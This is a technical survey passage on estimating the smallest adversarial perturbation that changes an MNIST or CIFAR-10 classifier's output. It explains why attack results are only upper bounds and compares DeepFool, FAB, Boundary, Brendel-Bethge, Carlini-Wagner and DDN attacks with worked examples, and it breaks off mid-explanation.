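# Estimating minimal adversarial perturbations for MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, and how far attack-based upper bounds can be trusted

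## What is being measured, and why an attack gives only an upper bound

An image classifier is a function that maps the pixel values of an image to a class, such as "7" or "truck". Researchers have known since 2013 that a neural network can label nearly every test image correctly and still often switch to a wrong class after a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation. The size of the smallest one is the distance from the image to the nearest point where the network's answer changes, so it measures how robust the network is at that image. Several theories of why adversarial perturbations exist also predict this distance, so testing them requires knowing it.

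Exact methods can compute the size of the minimal adversarial perturbation, but they do not scale to the large networks in common use. Most published figures therefore come from attacks, which search for class-changing perturbations and return the smallest one they find. The result can be larger than the true minimum but not smaller.

Much of the work uses two collections of small labelled images. MNIST contains handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 greyscale pixels, so the network takes 784 inputs. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs in ten classes, such as frogs, ships and trucks. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 inputs.

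### The boundary distance

For each class the network outputs a raw score, the logit, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. The decision boundary is the set of points where the two largest logits tie. Write f_k(x) for the logit of class k at image x, and d for the number of inputs. The boundary distance is then

$$d_p^*(x)=\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p\quad\text{subject to}\quad \arg\max_k f_k(x+\delta)\neq\arg\max_k f_k(x),\qquad x+\delta\in[0,1]^d .$$

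The minimal adversarial perturbation is the smallest change δ that alters the predicted class while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1, since an image cannot contain values outside this range.

Papers differ on which class the perturbed image's class is compared with. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, use the class that the network predicted for the clean image, as this report does. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use the true label, so an image that the network already gets wrong has distance zero. The two definitions agree on correctly classified images. Papers also treat ties differently. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, count a tie as a misclassification, while Marro and Lombardi give it to the class with the lowest index.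 If the tie goes to the original class, there may be no smallest perturbation that changes the class, only perturbations whose sizes get arbitrarily close to a limit. That is why Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, define the distance as an infimum, which has the same value however ties are resolved.

The subscript p stands for the norm used to measure the perturbation's size. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all inputs, ℓ2 is ordinary Euclidean length, and ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single input. People also use ℓ0, the number of changed pixels or input values, though it is not strictly a norm. The choice of norm affects what the smallest perturbation looks like. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) show that on VGG-19, a large image network,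 the perturbation spreads over all the pixels for large p and concentrates in a few as p approaches 1. If the largest change to any of d inputs is t, the perturbation's Euclidean length is at least t and at most t√d. The ℓ2 distance is therefore between 1 and √d times the ℓ∞ distance, where √d is 28 for MNIST and about 55 for CIFAR-10. Because this range is so wide, a reported distance is hard to interpret without its norm.

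### The linear case

For a linear classifier the minimum has a formula. Take two classes and a single score f(x) = w·x + b, with the sign of f deciding the class, and ignore the pixel range for the moment. To reach the boundary, δ must satisfy w·δ = −f(x). Hölder's inequality states that |w·δ| is at most ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The ℓq norm is called the dual of ℓp: ℓ2 is its own dual, and ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are dual to each other. So no perturbation shorter than |f(x)|/‖w‖_q can reach the boundary, and since some δ turns the inequality into an equality,

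$$d_p^*(x)=\frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_q}.$$

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the optimal perturbation explicitly. For ℓ2, it runs along w, perpendicular to the boundary. For ℓ∞, it changes every input by the same amount, in a direction determined by the sign of that input's weight. For ℓ1, the whole change can go into the input with the largest weight. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives the ℓ1 formula as one case of a lemma due to Melachrinoudis.

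Now put in numbers. Suppose an MNIST-sized classifier has 784 weights, each of size 0.1, and f(x) = 1.4.

| Distance | Dual norm of the weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 | 1.4 / 2.8 = 0.5 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.1 × 784 = 78.4 | 1.4 / 78.4 ≈ 0.018 |
| ℓ1 | 0.1 | 1.4 / 0.1 = 14 |

Because the weights are all the same size, the same perturbation attains all three minima. It moves every input by 0.018 in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight. The same classifier at the same image can look fragile when the distance is reported as 0.018 in ℓ∞ and robust when it is reported as 14 in ℓ1.

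The limited pixel range can make these distances larger. Most of an MNIST image is pure black, and a black pixel cannot get darker. Suppose half of the 784 inputs sit at 0 and would have to decrease to move the image toward the decision boundary. The other 392 must then produce the entire change in the classifier's output, so the ℓ∞ distance doubles to 0.036 and the ℓ2 distance rises to 0.71, while the ℓ1 distance stays at 14. A formula that ignores the pixel range therefore gives only a lower bound on the real distance. Croce and Hein account for the range exactly, with a projection that takes about as long as sorting the inputs.

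With more than two classes, the same formula gives the distance to the boundary between the predicted class and each other class, using the difference between their logits. The smallest of these distances is the minimal perturbation. A deep network is not linear, but near a given point it is approximately linear, with its gradients as the weights. Many attacks therefore apply the linear formula repeatedly, and the approximation is one source of their error.

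### What one misclassified point proves

Suppose an attack returns a point x′ inside the pixel range, and the network assigns x′ a different class from x. Then x′ is one of the candidates in the minimum above, so the minimum is at most ‖x′ − x‖. This proof holds however the attack found x′, even if its optimiser did not converge or its hyperparameters were poorly chosen. Anyone with the network can check the bound by running x′ through it once and measuring ‖x′ − x‖.

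In the linear example, an attack that returns a perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.6 shows that the distance is at most 0.6. This bound is 20% above the true distance, but nothing in the attack's output reveals that. An attack that returns no perturbation gives no upper bound.

The check does need some care.

- **Pixel range.** The point must lie in [0,1]^d, and the distance must be in pixel units. Many networks rescale their inputs first, and a length taken after rescaling is a different number.
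- **Rounding.** Image files usually store each value as one of 256 levels, so the smallest possible change is 1/255, about 0.004. If f(x) in the linear example were 0.14 instead of 1.4, the optimal ℓ∞ change would be 0.0018 per input. Rounding to the nearest level would wipe it out and return the original image. A real-valued x′ bounds the distance over real-valued inputs. It bounds the distance over actual 8-bit images only if it still changes the class after rounding.
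- **Arithmetic.** Good attacks end close to the boundary, where the top two logits almost tie, and the last digits of a floating-point sum can then decide the class. A point that fools the network in 32-bit arithmetic may not fool it in 64-bit. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthen their final perturbation by 2% to get safely across, which in the linear example turns 0.5 into 0.51.
- **Determinism.** Some models add random noise or random resizing at test time. One forward pass then shows only that the class changed once, and the distance itself needs a new definition, for instance in terms of the most frequent class.

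### Which way each bound points

Whether an attack gives an upper or a lower bound depends on which quantity a paper reports. The attack distance is an upper bound on the boundary distance. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation of size up to ε. An attack can only remove images from that share, so it also gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. Adversarial error is one minus robust accuracy, so the attack gives a lower bound on it. In all three cases, any error in the estimate makes the network look more robust than it is. Suppose a network classifies all 100 test images correctly, and 75 of them have a class-changing perturbation of size at most ε. An attack that finds such a perturbation for 60 images will give 40% robust accuracy when the true value is 25%, and 60% adversarial error when the true value is 75%.

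This causes trouble when someone compares two networks. The standard way to make a network more robust is adversarial training: at each step an attack perturbs the training images so as to raise the network's loss (its error score), and the optimiser then adjusts the weights θ to bring the loss L back down. For an image x with label y the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y).$$

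If the attack distance increases after training, the boundary may have moved away, or the attack may have become worse at finding it. Bastani and colleagues saw the second case on MNIST when they fine-tuned a network on adversarial examples from an older attack. The network appeared more robust when measured with that attack, but not when measured with their own, which solves a linear program in the region around the image where the network is exactly linear. Gradient masking, where a model's gradients stop pointing towards adversarial examples that do exist, can also make a network appear more robust than it is.

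### From single images to a curve

The robustness curve shows, for each ε, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and whose distance exceeds ε. A curve plotted from attack distances lies on or above the true curve everywhere. A minimum-norm attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation, yields the whole curve from one run per image, as Croce and Hein point out. A fixed-budget attack, which looks for any perturbation within a preset ε, needs a new run for every point on the curve.

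The whole curve is useful because different models' curves can cross, so their ranking depends on ε. RobustBench publicly ranks robust models at one fixed ε per norm. When Scionis and colleagues varied ε for these models, 17 of them moved by at least five places on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 norm.

Papers often report a mean or a median instead, and both can hide failed runs. Suppose five images have true distances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.2, so the mean is 0.6 and the median is 0.5. An attack finds the exact distance for the first four and nothing for the fifth. Averaging over successful runs only gives 0.45, which is below the true mean and therefore not an upper bound on it. If the failure is counted as infinity, the median stays at 0.5, and would stay there even if the attack also failed on the fourth image. Failures are not rare. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that on some datasets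 the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, could not fool the network on every image, however large they made ε. For their comparison, they used the smallest ε that fooled the network on 90% of the images.

Bastani and colleagues propose two other summaries. Adversarial frequency is the share of images with distance at most ε, and adversarial severity is the mean distance among those images. An attack always underestimates the frequency, but it can overestimate or underestimate the severity. With ε = 0.6 in the example above, the true severity is 0.37. An attack that misses the first image gives 0.45, and one that misses the third gives 0.3. Reporting the success rate with the summary, or better, reporting the curve itself, avoids these problems.

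### Why the exact problem is hard

The minimum is hard to compute exactly for networks built from ReLUs, units that output max(0, z). Deciding whether such a network has an adversarial example within ε of x has been proved NP-complete. A proposed x′ is quick to check, but a method that always settled the question in polynomial time would also solve many other hard problems, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Computing the boundary distance is at least as hard, since knowing the distance answers the question for every ε.

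The proof in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) encodes 3-SAT as a ReLU network. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like (A or B or not C). With 1 for true and 0 for false, "not v" is 1 − v, and the "or" of three values is 1 − max(0, 1 − v₁ − v₂ − v₃), which is 1 if any of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. The network sums the outputs of all n clauses, so it can output n exactly when the formula has a solution.

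The original proof had gaps. Network inputs are real numbers, so Katz and colleagues added a small sub-network meant to force each input close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange noticed in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) that it also let through every value in between. Their replacement computes |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only at 0 and 1. In the journal version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), they also show that one hidden layer is enough for hardness, and that the problem becomes easy if the number of ReLUs stays bounded. Once we fix which ReLUs are on and which are off, the network is linear and the search is a routine linear program. But 100 ReLUs already allow 2^100 on-off patterns, about 10^30, so exact solvers have to rule out most of them without checking them one by one.

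Katz and colleagues dealt with general properties of networks, while Marro and Lombardi proved the result for adversarial examples specifically. In their construction, every input of the starting image is ½ and ε is ½ in the ℓ∞ norm, so the allowed region is the entire cube of possible images. The network returns class 0 at the starting image. Everywhere else it treats each input above ½ as true and the rest as false, evaluates the formula, and returns class 1 if the formula holds. An adversarial example therefore exists exactly when the formula has a solution. The sharp threshold at ½ is possible because the inputs have finite precision. The complementary task, proving that no adversarial example exists within ε, is coNP-complete. A misclassified point is a short proof of an upper bound, but researchers don't expect equally short proofs of lower bounds to exist in general.

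Approximating the minimal perturbation is also hard. For the ℓ1 norm, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an answer within a factor of about ln n, where n is the number of neurons. Having few inputs would not remove the difficulty either. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) studied the related question of whether a network's output is ever positive. They showed that, under a standard assumption about 3-SAT, listing all the network's linear regions is essentially the best general method.

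These results concern the worst case. Marro and Lombardi chose networks that suited the proof, without considering how likely they are to arise in practice, and a network trained to read digits need not resemble a 3-SAT formula. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that under a standard complexity assumption some networks stay hard to verify even after small random noise is added to every weight, but says explicitly that this does not make typical trained networks hard. By contrast, *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) proves that gradient descent with small enough steps finds a small adversarial perturbation for most networks with random weights and layers that shrink in width. That perturbation need not be the smallest, however, and trained weights are not random. The theorems leave open how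 far an attack overshoots the minimum on a trained MNIST or CIFAR-10 network, so this has to be measured.

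## Attacks that approximate or follow the boundary

If a network were linear, one set of gradients would be enough to compute its boundary distance. DeepFool, introduced by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues in 2015, treats the network as linear near the current point, steps to where the boundary would then lie, and repeats. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) adds corrections that keep the result close to the original image. The Boundary Attack and the Brendel-Bethge attack instead start from an image that the network already assigns to another class and move along the boundary toward the original.

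### DeepFool

Let c be the class the network predicts for the original image, and let x_i be the point DeepFool reaches after i steps. The next step goes as follows.

1. For every other class k, compute the logit difference g_k = f_k(x_i) − f_c(x_i), which is negative as long as c beats k, and its gradient w_k.
2. Treat g_k as linear. The distance to the boundary with class k is then |g_k|/‖w_k‖₂.
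3. Take the class l with the smallest distance and step straight to its linearised boundary:

$$x_{i+1}=x_i+\frac{|g_l|}{\|w_l\|_2^2}\,w_l .$$

4. Stop if the predicted class has changed. Otherwise repeat from the new point.

The output is the sum of all the steps, extended by 2% as described earlier. For other norms, the distance and the step follow the linear formulas given earlier. With two classes, the procedure is Newton's method for solving f(x) = 0 with more unknowns than equations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that it usually fooled a network in fewer than three steps. On a 2015 laptop, attacking one image took 0.11 seconds for a small MNIST network and 1.1 seconds for a larger CIFAR-10 network.

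A two-pixel image shows what can go wrong. Let both pixels, u and v, start at 0, and let the score

$$f(u,v)=1-u-v+u^2$$

be positive for the original class. Its gradient is (2u − 1, −1).

- **First step.** At (0, 0) the score is 1 and the gradient is (−1, −1), with squared length 2. DeepFool moves by (0.5, 0.5). The score there is 0.25, so the class has not changed.
- **Second step.** At (0.5, 0.5) the gradient is (0, −1). DeepFool moves by (0, 0.25) and arrives at (0.5, 0.75), where the score is exactly 0.

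The endpoint is on the boundary, at distance √(0.5² + 0.75²) ≈ 0.901 from the original image. But the nearest boundary point, at about (0.306, 0.788), is 0.845 away. The endpoint's distance therefore overestimates the minimum by 6.7%, or by 8.8% after the 2% extension.

The error comes from the second step, which takes the shortest route to the linearised boundary from (0.5, 0.5) rather than from (0, 0). DeepFool never measures the total distance back to the original image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the method greedy and do not promise the optimal perturbation. In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) proved that the steps converge to a boundary point if the gradient changes smoothly, stays away from zero, and the boundary is close enough. They did not establish which boundary point the steps reach.

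In the ℓ2 norm, if no pixel is at its limit, the line from the image to the nearest boundary point meets the boundary at a right angle. An endpoint where the angle is different is therefore not the nearest. In the example, the boundary is horizontal at (0.5, 0.75), so the perturbation should point straight up, but it is 34 degrees from vertical. An endpoint that passes this test may still not be the nearest, because another part of the boundary could be closer.

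On real CIFAR-10 networks, DeepFool often fails this test. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues computed the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient at its endpoint, which should be close to 1. It averaged 0.89 for the small LeNet network, but 0.14 for ResNet-18 and 0.21 for WRN-28-10, which are much deeper. DeepFool also went past the boundary. On ResNet-18, most perturbations still changed the class after being shortened by nearly 10%. A search along the line back to the original image corrects the overshoot with little computation, but it can't correct the direction. On WRN-28-10, this search reduced the size of the typical perturbation from 0.19 to 0.16.

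The linear approximation is less accurate where the boundary curves more sharply. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured this curvature near CIFAR-10 test images. The boundary curved more in the directions their attack found than in random directions, so linearisation is less accurate in the directions where attacks rely on it. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter.

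### Successors of DeepFool

SuperDeepFool uses the right-angle condition to correct the direction. It first runs DeepFool until the class changes, at a point x̃. Then it computes the gradient w of the logit difference there, and keeps only the part of the perturbation that lies along w:

$$x\leftarrow x_0+\frac{(\tilde x-x_0)\cdot w}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w ,$$

where x₀ is the original image. If the new point is back in the original class, DeepFool starts again from it.

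Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tried several ways of alternating DeepFool steps with corrections. On a small CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool alone gave a median ℓ2 distance of 0.15 from 14 gradient computations. Running DeepFool to the boundary before each correction reduced the median to 0.10 but took 32 gradient computations. Following each DeepFool step with three corrections gave 0.14, only slightly better than DeepFool alone. They suspect that repeated corrections shrink the perturbation so much that they undo DeepFool's progress. They have convergence results for each operation separately, but not for the alternation.

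The correction works best on a nearly flat boundary. In the two-pixel example, it moves (0.5, 0.75) to (0, 0.75), which is back in the original class. DeepFool then ends near (0.13, 0.89), at distance 0.895. The next few rounds land on alternating sides of the nearest point, and their distances stay 5 to 6% above the minimum because this boundary curves sharply relative to its distance from the original image. The paper justifies the method with earlier findings that the boundaries of deep networks have low average curvature near real images.

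The improvement can change conclusions about a network's robustness. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues added max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small patch, to a ResNet-18. The median distance found by SuperDeepFool rose only from 0.16 to 0.21, while DeepFool's rose from 0.40 to 0.90, which suggested a much larger gain in robustness. On the network with pooling, DeepFool therefore overestimated the median minimal distance by a factor of more than four.

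DeepFool is still used despite this. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) treats DeepFool's output as the "worst case robustness" of networks defended by image filtering or adversarial training, although that output is only an upper bound.

*MiniFool* (2025) changes the objective rather than the search method. It is meant for physics data, where every input value has a known measurement uncertainty, and it weights changes by how plausible they are given that uncertainty. It therefore does not minimise the distance to the boundary in an ordinary ℓp norm.

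Recent pools of minimum-norm attacks use this family less. The seven solvers that Scionis and colleagues combined in 2026 do not include DeepFool, SuperDeepFool, FAB or the Brendel-Bethge attack, though one of the seven uses DeepFool's distance formula to choose its starting radius.

### The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack

Croce and Hein designed FAB to minimise the total distance, which DeepFool does not take into account. Like DeepFool, FAB linearises the logit differences and picks the nearest class, but it then differs in four ways.

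**Projection within the pixel range.** DeepFool computes each step without regard to the pixel range and then clips the result. In the earlier linear MNIST example, half the inputs are black and would have to get darker. DeepFool's first ℓ∞ step would change every input by 0.018, but clipping cancels half of the changes, so the score falls only from 1.4 to 0.7. FAB finds the closest point that is both on the linearised boundary and inside the range, so it changes the other 392 inputs by 0.036 and reaches the boundary in one step. If no such point exists, FAB moves to the corner of the pixel range closest to the linearised boundary.

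**Bias toward the original image.** FAB projects both the current point x_i and the original image x₀ onto the linearised boundary. Let δ_i and δ₀ be the two displacements. The next point mixes the results:

$$x_{i+1}=(1-\alpha)(x_i+\eta\,\delta_i)+\alpha(x_0+\eta\,\delta_0),\qquad \alpha=\min\!\left(\frac{\|\delta_i\|_p}{\|\delta_i\|_p+\|\delta_0\|_p},\ \alpha_{\max}\right),$$

clipped to the pixel range. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein set α_max to 0.1 and η to 1.05, which makes each step slightly too long so that it crosses the boundary. The weight α stays small because the linearisation is accurate only near x_i, and the original image is usually farther away.

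**Backward step.** Whenever FAB finds a misclassified point, it records the point if it is the closest so far, moves 10% of the way back to the original image, and continues from there, whereas DeepFool would stop.

At the end, FAB uses three forward passes to find where the class changes on the line between the original image and the best adversarial point found. It can also restart from a random point whose distance from the original image is half the best distance found so far.

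In the two-pixel example, suppose FAB has also reached (0.5, 0.5). The linearised boundary there is the line v = 0.75. The current point projects onto it at (0.5, 0.75) and the original point at (0, 0.75). The formula gives α = 0.1, and the next point is (0.45, 0.765), at distance 0.888. This point is misclassified, so FAB moves back to about (0.405, 0.689) and linearises again. The following point is at distance 0.864, so the excess has dropped from 5.0% to 2.3% in one round.

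Croce and Hein measured the effect of restarts on robust accuracy, averaged over six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and five values of ε. Going from 10 restarts to 100 lowered the average by less than one percentage point in ℓ2 and ℓ∞, but from 33.3% to 29.5% in ℓ1. Ten restarts had therefore missed many smaller perturbations in ℓ1. Running 100 restarts on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images took about 12,000 seconds.

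FAB computes the gradient of every logit at each iteration, which takes a lot of computation when there are many classes. A targeted version uses the boundary with only one chosen class at a time, though any misclassification still counts as a success. Croce and Hein report that the targeted version almost always gives better results than the standard one on CIFAR-10 and almost always gives worse results on MNIST.

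### The Boundary Attack

Some systems return only a label, without logits or gradients. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, showed that labels are enough to find small perturbations. Their Boundary Attack starts from random noise that the network assigns to a different class from the original image. Each iteration then has two parts:

1. Take a small random step that keeps the distance to the original image the same, and check the label.
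2. If the label is still wrong, move slightly toward the original image and check again. Keep the new point only if it is still misclassified.

The attack adjusts the size of both its random sideways steps and its steps toward the original image. Close to a flat boundary, about half of the sideways steps should stay on the misclassified side. If far fewer do, the boundary bends too much at that scale and the attack shortens the step. The attack has converged when it can no longer move toward the original image.

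The perturbation the attack finds depends on chance. Ten runs on the same image ended at two clearly different perturbations of similar size. A single run can therefore settle at a local minimum, though in this case that made little difference to the distance.

The main drawback is the number of queries required, which later label-only attacks have tried to reduce. According to the review in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026), HopSkipJump estimates the boundary's direction from many random queries around a boundary point. qFool and GeoDA use fewer queries for this estimate by treating the boundary as locally flat. CGBA searches along a semicircle that is certain to cross the boundary, however curved the boundary is.

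### The Brendel-Bethge attack

With access to gradients, there is no need to guess the boundary's direction. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, start from the closest image in the dataset that the network assigns to another class. A binary search of at most ten steps between this image and the original finds a point on the boundary. From then on, each step δ solves a small optimisation problem:

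$$\min_{\delta}\ \|x-\tilde x-\delta\|_p\quad\text{subject to}\quad \tilde x+\delta\in[0,1]^d,\quad b\cdot\delta=c,\quad \|\delta\|_2^2\le r .$$

Here x is the original image, x̃ the current point, b the gradient of the logit difference at x̃, and c the change in that difference needed to reach the boundary. The limit r keeps the step where the linear approximation is good. The attack gets as close to the original image as it can while staying on the linearised boundary and within the pixel range.

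The attack can also start from another attack's output. In the two-pixel example, with steps no longer than 0.1, it moves left from DeepFool's endpoint (0.5, 0.75) to (0.4, 0.75). The score there is 0.01, so the point is slightly on the original class's side of the boundary, and the next step corrects this. The boundary point just above, (0.4, 0.76), is only 1.6% farther from the original input than the nearest boundary point.

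The step limit r is the only parameter that needs setting, and making it 100 times larger or smaller changed the results by less than 15%. The starting point matters more, because an attack that follows the boundary from one place can miss a closer part of it elsewhere. Compared with eight settings and five runs per image, one setting with one run performed 15 to 19% worse, while one setting with five runs performed only 4% worse.

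### Inputs and costs

Every attack here returns a misclassified image or reports failure. The table lists the other differences. For DeepFool and the Boundary Attack, the compute figures are averages that Brendel and colleagues measured on ResNet-50, a network for photographs much larger than CIFAR-10 images.

| Attack | Needs | Model calls per image | Norms | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
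| DeepFool | Logits and gradients | 7 forward, 37 backward | Any ℓp with p ≥ 1 | Stops at the first misclassified point |
| SuperDeepFool | Logits and gradients | About 25 to 32 gradients on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks | ℓ2, with an ℓ∞ variant | Depends on low curvature |
| FAB | Logits and gradients | 2 forward and 1 backward per iteration, plus 3 forward per restart | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | Local search that may need many restarts |
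| Boundary Attack | Labels and a misclassified start | 1.2 million forward | ℓ2 | Very slow |
| Brendel-Bethge | Logits, gradients and a misclassified start | About 10 to 20 to come close to its final ℓ2 result | ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | Result depends on the start |

### When gradients near the image vanish

If a network's logits are very large, its probabilities round to exactly 0 and 1, and the gradient of the loss becomes zero even though the logits still vary. This does not affect DeepFool or FAB, which divide a logit difference by the length of its gradient. Multiplying all logits by a million multiplies both quantities equally and leaves the steps unchanged.

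Croce and Hein tested this on a CIFAR-10 network with very large logits, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Projected gradient descent, a fixed-budget attack that follows the gradient of the loss, left robust accuracy at 90.2%. After they divided the logits by a million, the same attack left it at 12.9% or 2.5%, depending on the step size. FAB left it at 0.3% without rescaling.

The problem is worse if the logits themselves are nearly flat around the image. Suppose the logit difference is 5 and its gradient has length 0.01. The linear formula puts the boundary at distance 500, although no two MNIST images can be more than 28 apart. DeepFool then jumps far outside the pixel range, and clipping brings it back to a point that may not be near the closest part of the boundary. FAB moves toward a corner of the pixel range instead. If the gradient is exactly zero, neither attack has a direction to follow,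 and FAB can recover only if a random restart begins at a point with a useful gradient.

The Brendel-Bethge attack avoids the flat region by staying on the boundary, where the top two logits tie and gradients are more likely to be informative. It still fails if the gradients there are wrong or missing, for instance because the model contains a non-differentiable step.

The Boundary Attack uses no gradients. Brendel and colleagues tested it on networks with defensive distillation, a training method that makes the logits very large at test time and so hides the gradient of the loss. The fast gradient sign method failed on these networks, but the Boundary Attack found small perturbations. Their median length was about 8% greater than on the undefended network for MNIST and about 50% greater for CIFAR-10.

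## Attacks that balance perturbation size against misclassification

An adversarial perturbation has to change the class and stay small. The Carlini-Wagner attack adds the perturbation's size to a penalty for keeping the original class and minimises the sum. The result depends on the weight of the penalty, and finding a good weight takes many runs. Some later attacks avoid these runs by limiting the perturbation's size and adjusting the limit as they go, while others adjust the weight during a single run.

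### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Whether the class has changed is a yes-or-no matter, so it gives gradient descent nothing to follow. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, replace it with a loss that falls to zero as the image approaches the boundary. Let y be the class that the network predicts for the original image. The logit margin

$$m(x')=f_y(x')-\max_{k\neq y}f_k(x')$$

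is positive as long as the network still predicts y. For the ℓ2 norm, the attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot\max\big(m(x+\delta),\,0\big).$$

The constant c weights the penalty. Once the class has changed, the penalty is zero and the size term shrinks the perturbation. This version accepts any wrong class. Carlini and Wagner targeted one wrong class at a time. With that approach, the estimate of the boundary distance is the smallest result over all wrong classes.

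They chose the logit margin after comparing seven losses on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The worst loss was cross-entropy, which earlier work had used most, and it led to perturbations three times as large as the best loss did. The gradients of probability-based losses change enormously between the original image and the closest adversarial example. For one such loss, the gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and about 2⁻¹ at the adversarial example. If the weight c is large enough to start the search, it is then far too large near the decision boundary. Logits change almost linearly between the two points, so one value of c can work for the whole run.

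The pixels must also stay between 0 and 1. Clipping them after every step can confuse optimisers that build up momentum. Clipping inside the objective creates flat spots, because a pixel pushed past its limit no longer has a gradient to bring it back. Carlini and Wagner instead optimise a new variable w for each pixel and set

$$x+\delta=\tfrac12\big(\tanh(w)+1\big).$$

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every w gives a valid pixel. A pure black pixel would need w = −∞, so in practice the range is stretched very slightly. With the best losses, the method for keeping pixels in range mattered much less than the choice of loss.

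### Choosing the constant

A one-pixel example shows the effect of a poorly chosen c. The pixel starts at 0, and t is its new value. The network assigns a different class when t is between 0.2 and 0.4 or above 0.6, so the boundary distance is 0.2. The margin is 0.2 − t for t up to 0.3, t − 0.4 for t between 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.6 − t for larger t. Plain gradient descent starts at t = 0 with a step size of 0.1 and clips t to the range from 0 to 1.

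| c | Path of t | Smallest class-changing t |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Settles at 0.15 | None |
| 0.41 | Rises slowly and crosses the boundary at step 17 | 0.200 |
| 8 | Jumps to 0.8, falls to 0.64 and 0.512, jumps to 1, falls again, and so on | 0.64 |

With c = 0.3, the size term stops the pixel before it reaches the boundary. With c = 8, the first step carries the pixel past the nearest region where the class changes. The size term then pulls it back to 0.512, where the original class returns and the penalty pushes it away again. The attack succeeds, but the perturbation it finds is 3.2 times the distance to the nearest boundary.

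Carlini and Wagner use the Adam optimiser, which rescales its steps and would not jump this far. But a large c causes a similar problem in an image with many pixels. The first steps go wherever the loss falls fastest, regardless of distance, and can lead to a part of the boundary farther from the original image than the nearest part.

The attack therefore runs a binary search over c, trying 20 values with 10,000 Adam steps each. It lowers c after a success and raises it after a failure. On MNIST, values below 0.1 rarely succeeded, while values above 1 always succeeded but gave larger perturbations. The smallest successful c gave a perturbation within 5% of the best found across all the values Carlini and Wagner tried for 70% of images, and within 30% for 98%. Even the best one found can be larger than the true minimum. To reduce the risk of a poor local minimum, they also start from several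 random points around the original image.

No single value of c suits every image in a dataset. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) found in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* that the best value ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ across MNIST images, and that adversarially trained networks often needed larger values. Searching only nine values of c took about 54,000 gradient computations per MNIST image.

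Carlini and Wagner adapt the method to the ℓ∞ and ℓ0 norms. For ℓ∞, the size term affects only the largest change, so gradient descent can swing back and forth between two pixels. They replace that term with a penalty on every change above a threshold, which they lower by 10% each time all changes fit below it. For ℓ0, they run the ℓ2 attack, freeze the pixel whose change contributes least, and repeat until the attack fails.

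*EAD* (2017) looks for perturbations with a small ℓ1 norm. Its objective penalises both the ℓ1 norm and the squared ℓ2 norm, as does the elastic net, the statistical method it is named after. The ℓ1 norm has a kink at zero, which makes ordinary gradient descent slow. *PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021) explains that EAD instead uses an algorithm called FISTA. After each gradient step, FISTA applies soft thresholding, which moves every change towards zero by a fixed amount and stops at zero. With a threshold of 0.1, the changes (0.5, 0.12, −0.05) become (0.4, 0.02, 0). EAD still has to search over c.

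### Adapting a radius instead

The Decoupled Direction and Norm attack (DDN) has no c. Rony and colleagues control the size of the perturbation directly, through a radius ε around the original image. Each step has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the current point, scale it to a set length, and add it to the perturbation.
2. Multiply ε by 1 − γ if the current point is misclassified, and by 1 + γ if it is not.
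3. Rescale the perturbation so that its ℓ2 length is exactly ε.
4. Clip the pixels to the valid range.

At the end, DDN returns the smallest class-changing perturbation it has seen. The starting radius is 1, and γ is 0.05. Suppose the perturbation already points in the best direction, where the boundary is at distance 0.95. The original image is correctly classified, so the radius first grows:

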